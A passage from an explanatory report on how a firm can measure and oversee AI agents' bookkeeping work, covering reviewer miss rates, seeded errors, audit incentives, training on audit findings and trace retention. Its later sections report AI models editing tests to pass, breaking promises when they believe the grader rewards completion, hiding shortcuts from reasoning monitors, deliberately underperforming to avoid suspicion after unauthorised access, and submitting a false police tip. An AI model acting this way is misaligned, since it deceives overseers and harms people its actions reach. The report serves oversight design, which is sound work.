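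Both problems get worse as agents improve. If Wrenfield's matching agent cut its error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reviewer would see an error about once every three months and have even more reason to trust the agent.

### Evidence from reviews of agents' work

The most detailed figures on how review changes as agents produce more work come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

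| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. This looks like approval fatigue, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors reviewers missed, and reviewers may have read the changes carefully before approving them. They may also have had less to add once an AI tool had commented. Reviewers also didn't simply approve AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance.

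The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring for work like Wrenfield's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software as something of an exception because its errors surface quickly. If people had stopped reading the company's code, a serious fault might still have crashed a program within days, but a payment credited to the wrong customer causes no crash that would reveal the mistake.

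The laboratory percentages probably don't apply to this kind of review either. Participants typically searched an image for a few seconds, while a reviewer at Wrenfield spends five minutes comparing documents. Hasty keypresses should matter much less at that pace. Fleck and Mitroff made the same argument about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a study in which rarity made no significant difference to them. But later research found that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real* describes one such study at hospitals in Boston and Wales. Reviewers of ledgers may well miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the company has to measure their miss rate itself rather than take it from an experiment with Ts and Ls.

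### How airports test their screeners

Airports have measured screeners' miss rates for years. Many X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, and the software tells screeners at once whether they caught the threat. Under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats.

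That figure doesn't mean they would find 88% of real bombs, because some of the images look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats.

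Projected threats may also improve detection by making targets more common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

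Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students searching for letters. They scattered 50 extra images with known targets among the ordinary ones and told students after each extra image whether they had found its target. In one experiment, this raised the share of targets found in the ordinary images from 68% to 76%. But the extra images helped only with the kinds of target they contained. When all of them showed a T, students found more Ts in the ordinary images but not more Os.

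### Seeding errors step by step

A seeded error is a known error that someone places in the work to test whether the checks find it. Wrenfield could add 15 a month to the 300 random matches its reviewers check. This would take 75 minutes a month and raise the share of errors in what they see from 0.5% to about 5%.

The person preparing them should start by listing the kinds of error that matter, taken from past incidents and from faults the company fears but has never seen. Because of Becker's result with Ts and Os, every important kind of error, including omissions, should appear regularly.

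You can make a seeded error realistic by taking a correct match from an earlier month and changing something the agent might plausibly get wrong, such as the choice between two customers with similar names. The agent's explanation has to change too, because if it still names the right customer, reviewers will notice the contradiction without opening a document. You can have the agent write a justification for the wrong customer in its usual style. To check whether the seeded errors are realistic, you can give a colleague 20 items, half of them seeded, and ask which ones look artificial. If the colleague does much better than chance, the seeded errors need more work.

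Seeded errors must stay out of live records. When Wolfe's group wanted to insert test cases into hospital systems, he found that one computer would try to bill someone and another would try to alert the state board of health. At Wrenfield, a seeded sanctions match could lead a reviewer to freeze a real customer's account. The company should add seeds only to the reviewers' queue, never to the ledger, and keep a list of them that reviewers can't see. A program should check each verdict against that list before it takes effect and discard any correction to a seeded item. At the end of the month, someone should confirm that all 15 seeds have left the queue and that none are in the ledger. The company must also exclude seeds from the estimate of the agent's error rate.

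The seeded errors should appear at random positions in the queue. Reviewers should know that the company uses them, but not which items contain them. Telling reviewers about the practice is fairer to them and may keep them alert. After each verdict on a seeded item, the program should reveal the answer.

The miss rate is the number of seeded errors missed divided by the number seeded. Suppose that over four months reviewers miss 18 out of 60:

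18 / 60 = 30%.

With only 60 seeds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%. At 30%, the company would need a clean sample of 427 matches instead of 299 to support its 1% limit. The average can also hide large differences between kinds of error:

| Kind of seeded error | Seeded | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Wrong customer | 20 | 4 | 20% |
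| Payment left out | 20 | 12 | 60% |

If most of the agent's real errors were omissions, reviewers would miss far more than 30% of them. Wrenfield should either seed each type of error in the same proportion as it occurs in the agent's real errors or weight the results to match. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct items, because a reviewer who flags everything would have a miss rate of zero.

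Fifteen seeds a month are too few to judge one person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time and using a large library of representative threats. Until Wrenfield has enough results to judge individuals, it should use the results it has to improve the review, not to rank staff.

Seeding isn't always better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases did not detect a larger share of cancers than screening with two readers. But seeding is much cheaper, and it also measures the miss rate.

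### The two-reviewer estimate

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers find the kinds of error that somebody thought to seed. Two reviewers who check the same items separately can estimate how many real errors they both missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of matches, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, so they have found 16 different errors between them. The method estimates the total as 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, which means they missed about 4.

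The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12 errors, or half. If this reviewer notices half of all the errors, the 10 errors found must be half of the total, so there are about

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

errors in the batch. Neither reviewer saw about four of them. The estimate also gives each reviewer's miss rate. The second missed half of the first one's errors, and the first missed four of the second one's 10, or 40%. With such small numbers, the result is rough. Five errors in common would have implied 24 in all, and seven would have implied about 17.

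The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the batch contains 10 obvious errors, of which each reviewer notices 80%, and 20 subtle ones, of which the first notices 20% and the second 10%. On average they again find 12 and 10, with about seven in common. The formula estimates about 18 errors in total, but there are 30, and both reviewers missed about 15 of them. The estimate also leaves out any errors that neither reviewer could notice, so it is best treated as a minimum.

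How well the formula works depends on what is being reviewed. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites an experiment in which people missed clearly visible letters largely at random. Missing a letter once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same image. If reviewers miss a wrong amount through similar lapses of attention, the formula should work fairly well, but it will work badly for an expired tax certificate that neither reviewer knows to look for.

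The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on names and the other on amounts, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss very little. Both should therefore check everything without conferring, and somebody should confirm each reported error before counting it.

Two language models are a poor choice of reviewers for this method. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. This overlap would lower the formula's estimate of missed errors, even if both models had missed many of the same ones.

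### Designing the review

The easiest way to prevent anchoring is to hide the agent's answer. Like the second agent that checks matches, a reviewer at Wrenfield should choose the customer and invoice from the original documents before seeing the first agent's choice. This takes longer than reading and accepting an explanation, so it suits the random sample better than the full queue of flagged matches. The documents should be one click away. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer may seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence.

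Reviewers should also be able to change their verdicts. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, giving one group a key to correct their answers reduced that group's misses of the rarest tools from 27% to 10%. Wrenfield could hold verdicts until the end of each session so that reviewers can go back and correct them.

Changing the question reviewers answer may also help. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not it contained one, and missed far fewer rare targets. Becker and colleagues note that picking an item every time produces a false alarm whenever there is no target, and that the low-prevalence effect returned when other researchers added a yes-or-no question. For ledger work, a reviewer could pick the most doubtful match in each batch of 20 and trace it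 back to the documents. The reviewer could then use the documents to decide whether the match was wrong, while participants in the experiments had to judge by eye whether an item was a target. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' work.

Limits on reviewers' workload matter because attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. The share of threats they detected began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

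Nobody knows the right limit for ledgers, but Wrenfield can look for it by comparing how many seeded errors reviewers miss early and late in a session. Reviewing its 300 random and 500 flagged matches takes about 67 hours a month, or a little over an hour a day for each of three people. If the volume doubles, the company should hire another reviewer, shorten the flagged queue or slow the agent down. Otherwise reviewers will spend less time on each item, and the company won't be able to tell by counting completed reviews.

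Aircraft maintenance offers a model for the most dangerous tasks. US airlines must list the maintenance work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. Inspectors belong to a separate unit, and ordinary maintenance supervisors can't overrule them. At Wrenfield, whoever set up the sanctions agent shouldn't review the alerts it dismisses, and the operations manager, who wants payments to go out on time, shouldn't be able to overrule the reviewer. The payment system must also wait for the reviewer's verdict. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the action goes ahead.

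Finally, because most of Wrenfield's work has no regular reader, staff need time, like Wu's weekly half-hour of reading, to use the results as their eventual user would, without a checklist. One week, a member of staff could read a customer's account statement and ask whether the customer would recognise every payment. Another week, they could look up last month's refund in a restored backup, or try to answer a regulator's question about a dismissed alert using only the stored records, which may lack the evidence to defend even a correct dismissal.

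### Whether to drop human review

A company might reasonably ask why it should keep human reviewers if they miss 30% of errors, get bored and cost far more than a language model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell while reversals stayed flat. Licensed accountants did much worse than Claude Opus 5 on Barton's bookkeeping tasks. In the study of scientific reviews, 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

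The argument is strong against routine approval but much weaker against a small number of careful checks. Someone who clicks "approve" on hundreds of matches a day probably adds little except someone to blame, and Wrenfield should stop asking for that. But even a reviewer who misses 30% of errors will find some that every model misses. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised but made only 46% of the same specific criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4% of survey respondents at a large AI conference agreed that the AI reviews had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. The survey measures opinions, and scientific papers are very different from ledgers, but none of this evidence supports removing people altogether.

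Wrenfield can settle much of the question by giving its own seeded errors to both the monitor and the reviewers. If the monitor finds 95% of wrong amounts and people find 90%, people can stop looking for wrong amounts. If both miss most omissions, the company should leave those to a nightly comparison of the bank statement with the ledger. People should keep reviewing the random sample even if the monitor finds more of every kind of seeded error, because the company needs a way to discover errors that nobody thought to seed and the monitor can't detect.

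## How rare checking shapes what agents do

The calculations so far assume that an agent's error rate is fixed and show how to measure it. But checking also changes how people work, because they tend to put their effort where somebody will notice it. Economists have worked out when this happens and tested it in the field. An AI agent has no salary to lose, but developers train its underlying model by rewarding results they can see, which causes some of the same problems.

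### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. In such jobs, a bonus makes people work harder but also shifts their attention toward the tasks that earn it. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid a fixed sum per item may stop looking after their machines.

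Suppose a clerk at Wrenfield divides her time between matching payments, which the company counts, and investigating doubtful ones, which it can't measure. An extra hour of matching is worth $40 to the company and an extra hour of investigation $60. If each extra hour of matching takes half an hour away from investigation, its net value is

40 − 0.5 × 60 = $10.

Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the company should offer a bonus of $10 for that hour, not $40, and even less if the clerk dislikes risk and the measure is unreliable. If the extra hour takes 40 minutes or more away from investigation, the company should offer no bonus.

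In the extreme case, the unmeasured task is essential and an hour of either task takes the same effort. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to spend all their time on it, so a fixed wage is best. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. If Wrenfield chose its matching agent by matches per hour, it would favour the agent that investigates least. It could instead split the work in the same way, sending doubtful payments to a separate agent that it never judges by speed.

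### The inspection game

Checking some of the unmeasured work gives people a reason to do it. Suppose the clerk gains *g* by skipping an investigation, and pays a penalty *F* if the company finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Skipping pays if *g* is greater than *qF*, so to deter her the company needs

*q* > *g* / *F*.

If skipping an investigation saves a clerk 20 minutes, worth $20, and the penalty is $500, the chance of detection must exceed 4% to deter her. Checking 299 out of 10,000 matches covers only about 3% of her work. If reviewers notice 70% of the skipped investigations they check, the chance of detection is about 2.1%, and the penalty would have to be about $950 to deter her. Rare checks work better against habitual skipping, because a clerk who skips 50 investigations in a month has a 65% chance of getting caught at least once.

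Game theorists call this the inspection game, in which the inspector also chooses how often to check. Suppose a check costs Wrenfield $5 and saves $100 on average when the clerk has skipped the work. If she skips less than 5% of the time, checking costs more than it saves. A manager who looks only at those figures will check less, and the clerk will skip more once she notices. The two choices are in balance only when she skips 5% of the time and the chance of detection is *g*/*F*. In that balance, doubling the penalty halves the checking and leaves the skipping at 5%. The company can do better by setting a rate of checking in advance and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing.

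### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. The projects cost an average of about $8,900. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told some randomly chosen villages that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

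To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from each finished road and asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction. They found that 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although the estimates ranged from about five to nine depending on the method.

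The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when every village was audited, because an audit did not make punishment certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which did not prove theft. Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

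People also cheated where checking was hardest. Reported prices were accurate even in villages that hadn't been promised an audit, probably because anyone can look up the price of sand, so the missing money came from overstated quantities. The auditors also didn't examine who had worked on the road, and in the audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Hiring relatives may have been another way to profit from the project, although Olken can't rule out that officials hired them because they worked well.

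Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the share of money missing hardly changed overall. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that villagers' monitoring reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but not where one was. The paper argues that people monitor less when they can rely on somebody else to do it. If the same is true in offices, Wrenfield's reviewers may become less careful when they know a second check will follow.

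### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied people who do the checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose its own auditor and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

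The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money.

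Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the new one, so the incentives had changed what the same people reported.

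The experiment can't show how much the repeated readings contributed on their own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. For example, repeated readings would give auditors little reason to be honest if factories could still reward lenient auditors with more work. So Wrenfield should not expect the same result from adding a few random checks while the operations manager still chooses the reviewers.

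### What carries over to a trained model

The villages changed their behaviour after reading a letter, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. A fine imposed after training has no effect on this process, so the nearest equivalent to a penalty is a low score during training.

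The arithmetic of the inspection game still applies to those scores. Suppose an agent in training can either trace each payment to its documents or guess the customer from the name. Careful work scores 1 if the agent finishes in time and 0 if it doesn't. The agent finishes in time 90% of the time, so careful work averages 0.9. Guessing always finishes in time and scores 1, unless the grader examines the documents and gives it 0. If the grader does so with probability *q*, guessing averages 1 − *q*, so training favours guessing whenever *q* is below 10%. At *q* = 2%, the grader would have to score a detected guess below −4 for careful work to have the higher average.

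Training requires an enormous number of scores, so developers prefer fast graders, such as automated tests. But a grader that checks only the log will give full marks to a backup that later fails to restore. Such training can reward agents for appearing to complete a task, which may be one source of the false successes that Advani counted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the tests.

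### Models that act on what they think a grader wants

A model may learn something more general than a particular trick. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use the term "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that is trying to follow their intentions.

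The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards something different from what the company's leaders want. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leaders want honesty. The other read the reverse. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and gave it a programming task it could complete only with that tool.

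They did this with an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour. It showed a similar gap in a second test, where it could falsify a regulatory report. In separate tests of programming style, the models that had learned to edit their tests also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the originals did. In one comparison, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

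These results come from a single training run of an older model on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the model in other ways. On some of the style tests, the increase between early and late versions was small or uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a warning can influence some models if they believe it. But a model that is honest because it expects a grader may behave differently without one. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to fail where oversight is absent or flawed, as it is for much of the work at Wrenfield.

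There is little direct evidence on whether agents put less effort into work that is hard to check. Advani's agents rarely claimed false success where the customer could check, but those tasks differed in other ways too. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single case doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

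Wrenfield could run its own experiment by stating in the instructions for a random half of the matching runs that a person will review every match. If the agent opens more documents or makes fewer errors in those runs, the expectation of a check affects its work. The company should carry out the promised reviews, both to keep its word and to count the errors, and should review the other half just as thoroughly so that the comparison is fair. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the expectation has no effect, because the agent may not believe the notice or may assume that somebody always checks.

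### Penalties that teach a model to stay silent

Penalising a model's written reasoning can make its shortcuts harder to find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

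Anyone judging the training by the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Monitors and reviewers at Wrenfield rely on the same kind of record. If the company marked an agent down for writing "I could not find the payment advice, so I matched by name", it might get fewer such sentences and just as many guesses. Wrenfield should score the match, not the agent's account of it, and never score an agent that falsely reports success above one that admits it couldn't finish.

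### Training on audit findings

Audits find some errors that quick graders miss, so it makes sense to use their findings to improve the agent. Wrenfield could send corrected examples to its model's supplier for further training, or rewrite the agent's instructions and keep whichever version makes fewer errors. Rewriting instructions doesn't change the model, but like further training, it selects for behaviour that passes the audit.

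Auditors often find errors late. When an auditor discovers in January that a match made the previous March was wrong, the company may already have replaced the model that made it, and the new model may not make the same mistake. The documents and the correct answer are still useful, because the company can test the new agent on the same task.

Findings are also scarce, and they are a biased sample. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 800 matches in a month and found 61 errors, and about 31 more probably remained among the unchecked matches. The company shouldn't treat every unchecked match as correct. If most of those 31 errors confuse similar names, treating them as correct would teach the agent to make the same mistake.

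Of the 61 errors, 60 were in matches that the monitor had flagged, so training on them mainly teaches the agent to avoid errors that the monitor detects. Suppose this removes 40 of the 60 and none of the estimated 32 that the monitor missed. The agent would then make 52 errors instead of 92, but the monitor would catch only 20 of them, or 38%, compared with 65% before. Wrenfield should measure the monitor's recall again after each round of training.

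A finding usually concerns the result, but training works better when the faulty step is known. If an agent took 20 steps to match a payment and chose the wrong customer, a low score for the whole attempt also discourages the steps that were sound. To find the faulty step, a reviewer can rerun the task with the first ten steps corrected and let the agent continue from there. If the result is now right, the fault was in those ten steps, and the reviewer can next correct only the first five. Halving the range each time finds the step in about five reruns, or more if the agent behaves differently between runs.

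This requires someone who knows the correct steps. In Mercor's law firm case, a reviewer searching the trace for a wrong action might not find one, because the mistake was not opening the addendum. Other errors, including most of the failures in Wu's system, begin outside the model, so training the model wouldn't prevent them.

### Keeping some audits out of training

Once audit findings shape the agent, a falling error rate in those audits may mean that the agent is doing better work or that it has learned what the auditors look at. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. If developers train against a reward-seeking model's misbehavior, the model may learn only what gets graded in that situation.

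Both field experiments avoided the problem by measuring results separately from the audits that carried consequences. In Indonesia, villagers heard about the engineers' survey only when the engineers arrived. In Gujarat, engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, and the results had no effect on anyone's pay.

Wrenfield could use its flagged matches for training and reserve the 300 random ones for measurement. Staff would still correct any ledger errors they found in the reserved matches, but would not pass those cases to whoever trains the agent or writes its instructions. The drawback is that the agent may keep making a mistake the company knows about. If a reserved check reveals a serious fault, the company should fix it and measure with fresh cases from then on.

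At least some reserved checks should use different evidence as well as cover different items. Suppose reviewers always compare the customer's name and the amount, and the agent learns to get those right while still choosing the wrong invoice. If the reserved checks use the same method, the measured error rate will fall there too. Olken's engineers used other evidence when they dug into the roads instead of relying on receipts. Wrenfield could ask a few customers each month to confirm which invoices they had paid. If the usual checks show errors falling from 50 a month to 10 while the customers' answers imply 35, much of the apparent improvement comes from the agent getting better at passing the checks.

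### Checks that look like ordinary work

A check measures normal behaviour only if the agent can't tell it apart from normal work. In Gujarat, factories knew their audit dates in advance, so they could have run their pollution controls only on those days, but the engineers' repeat visits were unannounced.

Models can also sometimes recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 had to choose between the code style a user wanted and one a grader supposedly preferred. It treated the choice as a test and used the user's style. They picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But a model may look more obedient than it is when it recognises a test.

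The simplest protection is to check finished work, as most of Wrenfield's reviews do, because the agent can't know which matches a reviewer will later choose. When the company needs to plant a test task, it should send the task by the same route as real ones and make it similar in content and difficulty. As with the errors seeded for reviewers, the company can disclose the practice without revealing which tasks are tests.

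The company can also look for signs that the agent recognises planted tasks. If the agent gets 0.1% of planted matches wrong but reviewers find errors in 0.5% of comparable real ones, either the planted tasks are too easy or the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. In both cases, the company should rely on the error rate from real work.

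## Tracing and repairing an error found late

Some errors will get past every check and be found months later. By then the agent may run on a newer model, the data it read may have changed, and other people may have relied on the result. Staff have to work out from old records what went wrong, how many other items the error affected and how to fix them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

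On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which described a sighting of "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms.

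A spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator read it and nobody was likely to ask about it. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

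Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and several other incidents, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. For the tip, this was partly luck, since Anthropic didn't control the spam filter. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't obviously explain the tip, because no instruction barred the model from submitting the form. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

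Anthropic had kept the log, so it could at least establish what the model had written. It couldn't do this for the agent that deleted jobs on its computing cluster, because it had no log of that agent's work.

### What a trace should hold

To explain an old error, staff need to see what the agent saw at the time and what it did next.

| Part of the trace | For one of Wrenfield's matches | What staff can't tell without it |
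|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | The line on the bank statement, the payment advice and that night's customer list | Whether the agent misread the data or the data was wrong |
| Versions | The model, the instructions and the tools | Which other matches the same agent made |
| Tool results | What each search of the customer database returned | Whether the agent ever saw the right customer |
| The change made | The ledger entry before and after, with its number and the time | What to reverse |
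| The agent's report | "Matched to customer by name" | Whether the agent disclosed that it had guessed |

The inputs are the easiest part to lose. If the trace contains only a link to a customer's record, someone who follows it in January will see the record as it is then, perhaps after a colleague has corrected the name. Wrenfield should save a copy, or link to a version that can't change. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model and agents can behave differently from one run to the next.

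Tool results should distinguish an empty answer from a refusal. Since the backup investigation, Wu's diagnostic tools have recorded a blocked command as a separate result. The trace should also keep the original error message. The cause of Wu's "Bad Gateway" message disappeared because three programs passed the error along in turn, and each left out part of it.

The record of a run should show which program wrote each part. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied public records of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of one team's 58 runs, the model supplier's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the program running the test then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the failures blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of the 25.

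A company can use the conventions that OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes for recording what software does, instead of inventing its own format. A span records one operation with its start and end times, and a trace consists of many linked spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and using a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. Standard fields record the agent's name and version, the model, and the arguments the agent gave to a tool.

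A trace that follows the conventions can still be incomplete. According to the course page *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, recording the model's input and output text is optional, and someone has to turn it on. Without that text, Wrenfield might know that the agent searched the customer database but not what it found. TinyFish points out that the fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits. Wrenfield would have to add that information itself, along with the number of each ledger entry.

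The conventions were also still officially in development in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version, according to the database company Greptime (2026). One version renamed the field for the model's supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so someone searching a year of traces may have to look under both names, and should be able to see which version each trace follows.

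### How long to keep traces

Traces are useful only if they still exist when somebody finds the error. The company should therefore keep them for the longest time it expects an error to go unnoticed, plus the time needed to investigate it.

The law may require much less. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include assessing people's credit or job applications, but probably not matching payments or running backups. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check which date is in force.

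Keeping traces for six months would not be long enough for Wrenfield. In the original example, the matching agent began to confuse similar names on 1 March, and an auditor found the error the following 1 January. By then, the traces from before July would be gone. Those traces cover 200 of the 500 wrong entries, including the first ones, which are the most likely to show how the fault began.

For matches, 18 months would cover the time until the next year-end audit and leave several months to investigate. For sanctions alerts, seven years is more sensible, because Starling's fault went unnoticed for five and a half years. The company can't set these periods from its own incident reports, because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet.

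Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the trace of one match takes 100 kilobytes, a year of matches takes 12 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason to delete traces, since they contain customers' names and payments. Wrenfield could store the text separately, with tighter access and its own deletion date, and keep the versions, times and entry numbers for longer. The course page on OpenTelemetry also recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

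### What to do when an error comes to light

Suppose the auditor has just shown Wrenfield one payment credited to the wrong customer. The company should take six steps, some of which can overlap.

1. Stop the task, or at least the part that may be faulty. Save the agent's current settings before anyone changes them, and suspend the deletion of old traces.
2. Find the last known good state, meaning the latest point at which a check that could have detected this fault found nothing. A clean random sample from June doesn't count, because it could easily have missed 50 wrong matches in 10,000.
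3. Bound the affected items by searching the traces for what the wrong matches have in common. If the agent confuses similar names, staff can check all the payments from customers with similar names, about 2,000 over ten months, in roughly 167 hours. They also need to look for later matches that went wrong because of an earlier one.
4. Widen the search to similar work. The agent that clears sanctions alerts may use the same model, and there a confused name could do far more harm. Staff should also check a random sample from outside the bound. If it contains the same kind of error, the bound is too narrow.
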